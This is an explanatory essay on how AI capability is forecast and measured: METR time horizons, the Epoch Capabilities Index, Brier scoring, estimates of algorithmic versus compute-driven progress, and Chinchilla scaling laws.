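# How compute, data and better models affect forecasts of AI capability

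## What is being forecast, and what makes a forecast good?

AI capability forecasting is the practice of predicting what AI systems will be able to do at a later date. Governments use these forecasts to decide when they will need new rules, companies to plan spending on chips and data centres, and researchers to judge how much time remains for safety work. Many of the best-known forecasts concern "artificial general intelligence", a loose term for systems that match people at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecast can't be scored if its date shifts by 69 years with the wording of its target, so the forecasts that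 can be checked concern narrower quantities that a test can measure.

Forecasters use three broad methods. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements of capability and extends it into the future. Input-based models project the chips, money and research effort that developers will put into AI, then convert those inputs into a forecast of capability. Judgemental forecasting uses the probabilities that experts, experienced amateur forecasters, prediction markets or AI systems assign to future events.

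### Compute, data and algorithms

Compute is processing power, and the compute that goes into an AI system is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the developer ran to train it. If a developer runs the same chips for twice as many weeks, training compute doubles. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the main stage of training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Systems also use compute every time they answer a question. Since early 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from this later use of compute and from refinements after the main training stage, so training compute is a less complete measure of a developer's effort than it used to be.

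Data is the material a system learns from, such as web pages, computer code, pictures, and worked answers written by people or other AI systems. The choice of data matters as well as the amount, so developers remove duplicates and harmful material before training. A general system trained further on a large collection of radiological images should get better at reading scans, with no change to its design.

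Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into capability. One example is the attention mechanism, which lets a system give more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning of a sentence. Another is training systems to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which produced the "reasoning" systems that appeared from late 2024.

Algorithms, unlike compute, have no natural unit, so researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way. This measure often includes gains from better data, in which case "software progress" is a more accurate name.

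Effective compute puts the two together: it is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Suppose a developer trains one system with 10²⁵ FLOP, and two years later trains another with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. Training compute has risen fourfold and effective compute twelvefold. The same idea falls out of the formula that Ho and colleagues fit,

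$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $C$ is capability, $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and $b$ reflects the quality of the algorithms. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$, capability rises exactly as if the developer had multiplied $F$ by $e^{\Delta b/k}$. That multiplier is the efficiency factor (about six a year on their central estimate, with a range across their estimates from one to fifty). The logarithm has a consequence of its own: equal steps in capability cost equal multiples of compute, so each step is more expensive than the last.

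### Three ways to measure capability

Benchmark scores are the most direct thing to forecast. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed marking method, and the score is usually the percentage a system gets right. Scores tend to follow an S-curve as systems improve, flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. On the flat parts, the score gives almost no information about how capable a system is. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI systems that would both score 0% on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. They also note that two far later systems would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict scores on a benchmark that systems have nearly mastered for years without knowing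 anything about AI progress. Forecasting scores on a benchmark that no system has begun to solve is hard because nothing yet shows where the steep part begins.

The time horizon measures capability in units of human working time, which avoids a ceiling of 100%. It comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the original method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task involves rewriting a financial tool so that it runs some thirty times faster.

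METR then timed people. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 attempts, for a total of 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt cannot dominate. For 21 tasks without human timings the researchers made their own estimates. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Last, the researchers fitted a curve for each system:

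$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is four to six times shorter in the data of Kwa and colleagues. If the factor is five, a system with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed about 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and about 36% of the time on four-hour tasks.

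A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI system with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and experienced staff would be quicker.

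By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published new evaluations in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A forecast of "the time horizon in 2028" therefore needs to specify which set of tasks it refers to.

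Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, instead combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per AI system, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as its *Overview* describes. Few systems have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so the index uses item response theory, a technique that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exam papers. Suppose system A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, while system B scores 99% and 50%. These scores show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty. If system C has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 70%, it can then be placed above B. A statistical fit estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every system at once.

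Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which has the same shape as METR's:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the capability of the AI system and $D_b$ the difficulty of the benchmark. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ differs between benchmarks and strongly affects how much a gain in the index raises the score. In Epoch AI's comparison of two equally difficult benchmarks, a system that goes from 140 to 150 on the index raises its expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. So a steady rise in the index can appear as a sudden jump on one benchmark and a slow gain on another.

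The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other system relative to those two. Because the index combines so many tests, its points have no meaning outside it, unlike a time horizon, which translates into hours of work. A single number is a simplification, but a defensible one, because systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks.

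Neither the time horizon nor the ECI uses release dates or training compute in its calculation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point this out for METR's time horizon in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and Epoch AI states it for the ECI. If either measure rises steadily with time or compute, the pattern comes from the test results, so a forecaster can check a prediction about it without circular reasoning. The two measures are not independent, however, because Epoch AI includes METR's time horizons among the ECI's benchmarks.

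### How to score a forecast

Every forecast has a lead time, the time between making it and the date it is about. A forecast made in January 2026 about January 2027 has a lead time of one year. Accuracy figures mean little without the lead time, because nearly any method does well a week ahead.

Forecasters give probabilities for events that either happen or don't. Good probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Calibration isn't enough, because someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

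The Brier score also rewards forecasters for committing themselves. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better; perfect foresight scores 0, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. It also makes honesty the best policy. If the true probability of an event is $p$ and a forecaster states $q$, the expected penalty is

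$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is zero when the forecaster states the true probability. The second does not depend on the forecast, so no amount of skill can reduce it. It is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening.

A raw score says little until there is something to compare it with. The skill score supplies the comparison:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of a reference forecast}}.$$

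A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means one as good as the reference, and a negative number means one worse than the reference. The invented example below compares an expert's forecasts with those of a simple trend line on four questions about the coming year.

| Event | Expert | Trend line | Happened? | Expert's squared error | Trend line's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longest time horizon doubles | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
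| Some system passes 50% on benchmark X | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The top ECI score rises by 25 points | 0.6 | 0.3 | no | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Some system passes 90% on benchmark Y | 0.1 | 0.2 | no | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | | 0.105 | 0.0525 |

A "no change" forecast gives 0% to all four events and has a Brier score of 0.5. The expert's skill relative to that forecast is 1 − 0.105/0.5 = 0.79. It is 0.58 relative to a constant 50% forecast, and −1 relative to the trend line, because the expert's error is twice as large as the trend line's. All three figures are correct, so a claim that a forecaster "has skill" is incomplete unless it names the reference forecast. One question accounts for 0.36 of the expert's total error of 0.42, so the ranking depends mostly on one bad forecast. It would take many more than four questions for a difference in Brier scores to reflect anything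 stable.

For quantities that grow by doubling, forecast error needs to be measured on a logarithmic scale. The error is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between outcome and forecast, which is the number of doublings by which the forecast missed. A forecast of one hour for a time horizon that turns out to be three hours misses by about 1.6 doublings, while a forecast of 30 hours for a horizon of 32 misses by about 0.09, although both are off by two hours. Errors in doublings convert easily into time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, and at that pace a forecast that misses by one doubling is about seven months early or late.

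The skill formula also works with these errors, and it shows how much skill depends on lead time. At the same pace, a "no change" forecast is off by about 1.8 doublings after a year but only 0.43 after three months. A forecast that misses by half a doubling therefore has a skill of about 0.7 at one year and a negative skill at three months. The outcome is also measured with error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

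A forecast can be scored properly only once its date arrives, and few AI forecasts have reached theirs. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The usual substitute is a backtest, which fits a forecasting model to early data and scores it on later data. Ho and colleagues ran one on their capability scale, extending the straight-line trend among leading systems from September 2024. The trend slightly underestimated the following year, probably because reasoning systems arrived. They had deliberately chosen the most unfavourable start date. Estimating the typical error would take many start dates and several lead times.

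Backtests can also make a method look better than it is when they use information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast. Epoch AI refits its index as new results arrive, so older systems' current scores may differ from those a forecaster would have had at the time. Testing on unseen data doesn't always test how well a method predicts the future. Nguyen and Fithian compared ways of estimating the time horizon using the Brier score, among others, and held back part of the data each time. Their better score means a better estimate of how success depends on task length, but it isn't evidence about next year, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

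### Two questions about compute and data

Whether more compute and data make AI systems more capable is a different question from whether they make forecasts of that capability more accurate. The two are easy to confuse because they share the same terms. In the question about capability, "compute" means the operations used to train a system, and "data" means the text and images it learns from. In the question about accuracy, "compute" means what the forecaster uses to run simulations or an AI forecaster, and "data" means records of past progress, such as benchmark results, human completion times, and the sizes and dates of training runs.

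Even a perfect relationship between effective compute and capability can produce a mediocre forecast. If the formula of Ho and colleagues held exactly, a forecaster would still have to predict next year's effective compute. With their average value of $k$, 0.168, getting it wrong by a factor of three shifts the forecast by about 0.18 units on their scale, a third of a normal year's progress at the leading edge. A forecast can also be accurate without using any such relationship. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, a "no change" forecast would have no error and take almost no work to produce.

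Faster growth in the inputs can make forecasting harder, because more doublings fall within the same lead time, so a given percentage error in the growth rate produces a larger forecast error. AI forecasters are the one case where an input to AI capability could also directly improve forecasts. Extra training compute might make them better at assigning probabilities, including probabilities about AI, but only their scores on resolved questions can establish that.

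## How much of past AI progress came from compute, data and algorithms?

Anyone who makes an input-based forecast needs to know how much each input has contributed so far. Compute is the easiest input to measure, so researchers estimate what it contributed and attribute the rest to software.

In growth accounting, economists estimate how much of a country's growth comes from extra workers and machines, and treat the remainder, the Solow residual, as the effect of better technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that estimates of algorithmic progress are usually residuals too. A residual includes any errors in the rest of the calculation, so if a researcher underestimates the effect of compute, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high.

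### The calculation step by step

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues allows a worked example. On that scale the best AI systems have improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. For compute, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use an estimate that the training compute of notable AI systems has grown 4.1-fold a year. With the average value of $k$, the capability that a proportional increase in compute buys, the growth in compute explains

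$$0.168 \times \ln 4.1 \approx 0.24 \text{ units a year.}$$

That leaves about 0.31 units a year for software, or 57% of the gain in capability. The efficiency factor is then $e^{0.31/0.168}$, a little over six, which agrees with the central estimate Ho and colleagues reach by calculating it for each system separately.

The answer depends on $k$, and measuring $k$ requires systems that differ only in compute. Ho and colleagues found three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each with four systems of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. The families gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. As a check, Ho and colleagues also fitted one line through every system whose training compute they could estimate, which gave 0.22. The table repeats the same calculation for each of these four values.

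| Value of $k$ | Where it comes from | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain left for software | Compute's share | Implied efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Llama 3.1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 31% | 24× |
| 0.168 | Average of the three families | 0.24 | 0.31 | 43% | 6.4× |
| 0.20 | Llama 2 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 51% | 3.8× |
| 0.22 | All systems together | 0.31 | 0.24 | 56% | 3.0× |

The last column is close to Ho and colleagues' own results for the same four cases, which are 20×, 6×, 4× and 2.7×. The column varies eightfold because $k$ is in an exponent. Compute's share of the gain varies much less, from about a third to a little over half. The claim that compute supplied somewhere near half of recent progress is therefore better supported than the claim that training becomes six times more efficient each year. Compute's share also depends on how fast compute grew. Gundlach and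 colleagues note that compute has grown faster for the top-performing systems than for notable systems in general, and at fivefold growth the average $k$ would put compute's share at 49%.

### Published rates

The estimate forecasters have used most comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. From hundreds of language systems, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss (a system's error when it predicts the next piece of a text) fell about threefold a year. Between 2012 and 2023 that compounds to a gain of roughly 22,000×. A later calculation with updated data put the 95% interval for the yearly rate at 1.5× to 64×.

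Anson Ho, first author of that paper and the later one on the capability scale, reviewed the available estimates in February 2026 for Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess is that software progress is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes refinements after the main training stage, such as the training that produces reasoning systems. Nobody outside the companies has good data on how much compute those refinements use, so this part of the estimate is a judgement.

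The simplest way to measure software progress gives noisy results. A researcher picks a narrow band of capability, finds later systems that reached it with less compute, and fits a line. When Ho and colleagues did this for ten bands, the estimated yearly gains ranged from 2× to 400×. The method is least reliable when systems are released close together. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million×.

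### Inputs that grew together

Small samples are part of the trouble, but more data of the same kind wouldn't cure it. Compute, data, research staff and the calendar have all moved in one direction. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year while the logarithm of compute rises by 1.41, then every pair of values that satisfies

$$1.41\,k + g = 0.55$$

fits the record equally well, where $g$ is the yearly gain from software. All four rows of the table satisfy it. To choose between them a researcher needs systems that broke the pattern, for example a very large system built early or a small one built late. There are few of these, and their developers often had unusual reasons for building them.

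Estimates of the rate of software progress also depend heavily on the statistical method. Ho and colleagues fit a single line through all systems, ignoring release dates. This attributes to compute the gains from software that improved at the same time, and gives a rate of 2.7× a year. A regression that includes both compute and release date gives about 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Comparing systems within families that share a recipe avoids the problem, but three families from one company are weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry.

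Forecasters also have difficulty separating the causes of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect the available figures. Total staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. Better methods could therefore have come from more researchers, more experiments, or both. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate the two by looking at how companies responded when the relative price of staff and compute changed, but their results were inconclusive. The answer matters for forecasts of a world with many researchers and few chips.

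### Developers choose how much compute to use

The 2024 estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers decide how large a training run to do after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. Software quality, which outsiders can't see, may therefore be correlated with the observed size of the run.

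Estimates of algorithmic progress can be biased if companies with better methods tend to train at smaller or larger scale than others. Suppose one company's methods are so good that it can beat its rivals with a modest training run, while a weaker company needs a huge run to keep up. An outsider comparing the two would conclude that scale matters little, attribute improvement that came from scale to the passage of time, and so overestimate algorithmic progress. If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, the outsider would instead overestimate the effect of scale and underestimate algorithmic progress.

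Whitfill bases the claim that the 2024 estimate is too high on a single comparison. In the usual formula, the part of the loss that comes from limited data is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to a power $\beta$. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed find that $\beta$ is about 0.37, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* found about 0.04. Ten times as much data would remove 57% of that part of the loss if $\beta$ is 0.37, but only 9% if it is 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by $\beta$, so it could be about nine times too high. This factor applies to the exponential growth rate, so taken at face value it would turn a threefold gain each year into a gain of roughly 13%.

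Whitfill also ran simulations to see how large the bias could be. He took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, set true progress at 45% a year, and varied the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size. The standard method gave an estimate of 93% a year with a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% with +0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

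The 2024 paper had already offered another explanation for its low $\beta$, the large scale of the language systems in its data. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, since the studies differ in many ways besides selection bias. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho concedes that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods agree on it. This agreement is weak evidence, since the methods rely on similar records of past systems and share many of their flaws.

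Ho's better argument compares two models trained with about the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Ho calculates from this that efficiency improved by 2× to 5× a year. This is one comparison on one test, and developers of newer systems have had years to train with tests like MMLU in mind, but the result is hard to reconcile with a gain of 13% a year.

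### What experiments find

Whitfill suggests using experiments to isolate the effect of algorithms, because an experimenter can change the algorithm and hold everything else constant. Gundlach and colleagues did this for language systems. They started from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language systems, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They replaced one modern feature at a time, a method called ablation, and measured how much more compute the system needed to reach the same loss.

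Most features reduced compute needs only a little. A newer activation function, the small formula inside each artificial neuron, reduced them by a factor of 1.17. A better way of representing word order gave a 1.44× reduction, and an improved optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the system's internal values in a stable range. Using different schedules for the speed of learning changed compute needs by less than 5%.

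Forecasters who multiply together the published gains from individual features will overstate progress. Together with the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern system with an LSTM directly, the gain at the same loss was 7.9×. For four features added after the first Transformers, the product was 3.55× and the measured gain 1.33×. The products are too large because removing one part from a system that engineers have built around it exaggerates what the part contributes. In Gundlach and colleagues' analogy, a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the rest of the modern car is designed for a different engine.

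The 7.9× gain leaves most of the historical estimate of 22,000× unexplained. For three improvements that they couldn't test well, Gundlach and colleagues took generous values from other studies: 3× for better data, about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces, and 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the system for each piece of text. Multiplying these by the 7.9× gives about 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than the historical estimate.

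### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer uses attention to look at all the earlier words at once. They trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. After they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no system can avoid, the results followed

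$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is training compute and $A$ is a constant for each design. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks small, but it compounds. Setting the two losses equal shows that the LSTM's extra compute grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power $0.093/0.067 - 1$, or about 0.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments the advantage was 7.9× at a high loss and 29× at a lower one.

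In the same test, the later Transformer features barely changed the exponent. They help by about the same factor at every scale, and so does the optimiser.

A second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas that the benefit of switching to this rule is also larger at high levels of compute.

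They then extended the fitted curves to the training budgets of 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth 352× at that scale, Chinchilla scaling 3.7×, and everything that doesn't depend on scale 2.6×. Together these make about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Because gains multiply, shares have to be worked out in logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.88.$$

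So two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The remaining gap to 22,000× is a factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better data, errors in the exponents and many small innovations they didn't count. But at $10^{16}$ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have given a gain of only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give for hardware.

If this is right, a rate of "algorithmic progress per year" is incomplete without a baseline. For example, if a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers uses more compute each year, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×.

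### The extrapolation problem

The main objection is that the headline result extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The LSTM runs stopped below about $10^{17}$ FLOP, and the result extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude. The project used eight GPUs for three days. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that scale-dependence might itself change with scale.

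Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their results are to the gap between the two exponents by changing it by 25% in each direction. When they constrained the curves to match the losses they had measured at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in each case, so the claim that progress was concentrated is more robust than the estimate of the total gain.

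Even that test may be too lenient. Published exponents for Transformers range from 0.092 to 0.154, depending on the data and how researchers split up the text. That spread is more than twice the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM. Comparing the two under identical conditions is still fair, but the gap might not hold under other conditions. The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs.

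Independent work gives some support to the fitted curves at intermediate scale. At the compute levels of 2017, the curves give the Transformer an advantage of about 77×. The 2024 paper attributes 60× to the change of design, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20× to 50× at around $10^{19}$ FLOP. Droppo and Elibol also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech, although several other studies found that exponents barely differ between designs. Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that a single efficiency multiplier is the wrong formula. That is fair for LSTMs and Transformers within the measured range, but applying it at the scale of current training runs is still an extrapolation.

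### Better data

The missing gain could also have come from data. Ho compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10× a year, training should have become about a million times more efficient over that period, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Changes in the training data are harder to see from outside and may have been much larger than the changes in design.

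*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, makes the fullest case for this view. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and rebalance their data and add large amounts of synthetic data, which AI systems generate, often for the tasks developers care about. Companies also pay heavily for data produced by people. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. This spending shows that developers believe better data matters, but it doesn't measure how much the data improves their models.

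Distillation is the clearest example of how data can replace compute. A developer trains a small system on the outputs of a larger one, and the small system learns much faster than it would from ordinary text. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an earlier Google system, with 3% of the training compute. Part of this reduction appears only because researchers usually count the compute that trained the small system and leave out the compute that trained the larger one. Synthetic data creates the same accounting problem.

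Distillation makes it cheaper to match an existing capability, so it speeds up companies that are catching up. It helps the leading companies much less, because someone has to build the larger system before anyone can distill it. A forecaster who applies an efficiency gain measured on followers to the leaders will overestimate how fast the leaders will improve.

Researchers don't yet know how much of the measured progress came from better data. In their 2024 paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say that their figure combines the effects of better algorithms and better data, and they leave separating the two to future research. One check is evidence against distillation as the main explanation. If distillation had a large effect, adding distilled systems to the analysis should have raised the estimate. Instead, it fell from about 6× to 5× a year when Ho and colleagues added them along with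 a fourth family of systems. The evidence is weak because companies rarely disclose whether they distilled a system, so the original sample, which was meant to exclude distilled systems, may have included some.

Cleaner web text also seems to explain only a modest part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments themselves. The largest comparison they cite reports a 10× efficiency gain for its own new dataset, but most of the older web datasets it tested were within 3× of each other. If data explains most of the progress, most of its effect must come from synthetic data and the material companies use after the main training stage, and there are no good public measurements of either. The most suggestive evidence for this is Ho's observation that capability kept improving over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't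 easily explain that, but better data could. But public estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024, so compute may have grown more than outsiders think.

### What this means for a forecast

As long as compute keeps growing at its past rate, the dispute has little practical effect. Every row of the table gives the same forecast of 0.55 units a year, so a forecaster who credits the wrong input will still get the forecast right.

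The rows separate when compute growth changes. If training compute stood still, the table would predict yearly gains of between 0.24 and 0.38 units, depending on $k$. Even these figures assume that software would keep improving at the same speed without more compute, which is the assumption that Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the alternative with an extreme formula,

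$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $A$ is 100 and $T$ is 10, capability is 100. Doubling the quality of the algorithms changes nothing, while doubling compute raises capability to 400. Once algorithms are good enough for the available compute, progress stops until compute grows again.

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives a less extreme result. Only 12% of the gain, measured in logarithms, came from changes that help equally at every scale. If compute stopped growing and nobody found another design as important as the Transformer, progress would fall from 2.1× a year to about 1.09×. Such a design might also become harder to find, because an algorithm that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small test.

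There are two reasons to expect a milder slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have favoured algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling. With a fixed budget, developers could look for different ones. Gains from better data may also depend less on compute, although nobody has shown this. The published rates of 3×, 6× or 10× a year all come from a period when compute was growing several-fold a year. Using one of them in a forecast with flat compute assumes that the rate would hold without that growth, which can't be tested against the historical record.

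## How far can scaling laws predict what an AI system will be able to do?

Developers have better evidence about compute than the historical record, because they can run experiments. They train many small systems of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They then use the formula to predict the loss of a system so expensive that they can afford to train it only once. These predictions of loss can be very accurate, but most people who want a forecast want to know what the system will be able to do.

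### The Chinchilla formula

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language systems, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and described the final loss as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, which would remain even with perfect training. $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from learning from a limited amount of text.

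Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute is $C \approx 6ND$. With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. The best split is the point where moving compute from one to the other gains nothing, which happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. If the developer keeps to that split as the budget grows, both penalties shrink in proportion to

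$$C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs and refitted the constants as $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. These values give a combined exponent of 0.178, so ten times the compute divides both penalties by $10^{0.178}$, or about 1.51.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
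|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 74 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0800 | 0.0761 | 1.973 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.0531 | 0.0505 | 1.921 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 780 billion | 12.8 trillion | 0.0352 | 0.0335 | 1.886 |

The first row is close to the compute used to train Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter system that the formula is usually named after. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, the part above $E$, so halving that part takes about 49 times the compute. The total loss falls by only 2.7% between the first two rows because $E$ makes up most of it. This raises the typical probability that the system gives to the actual next token from 13.9% to 14.6%.

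### How later work corrected the laws

Under the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute should go toward 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Under Chinchilla scaling, the rule proposed by Hoffmann and colleagues, both should increase to about 3.2 times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

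Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to Kaplan and colleagues' method, which was to plan every run for 130 billion tokens and use the loss partway through as an estimate for shorter runs. A run planned to be short reaches a lower loss than a long run does after the same number of tokens, so this method made training on less text look worse than it is.

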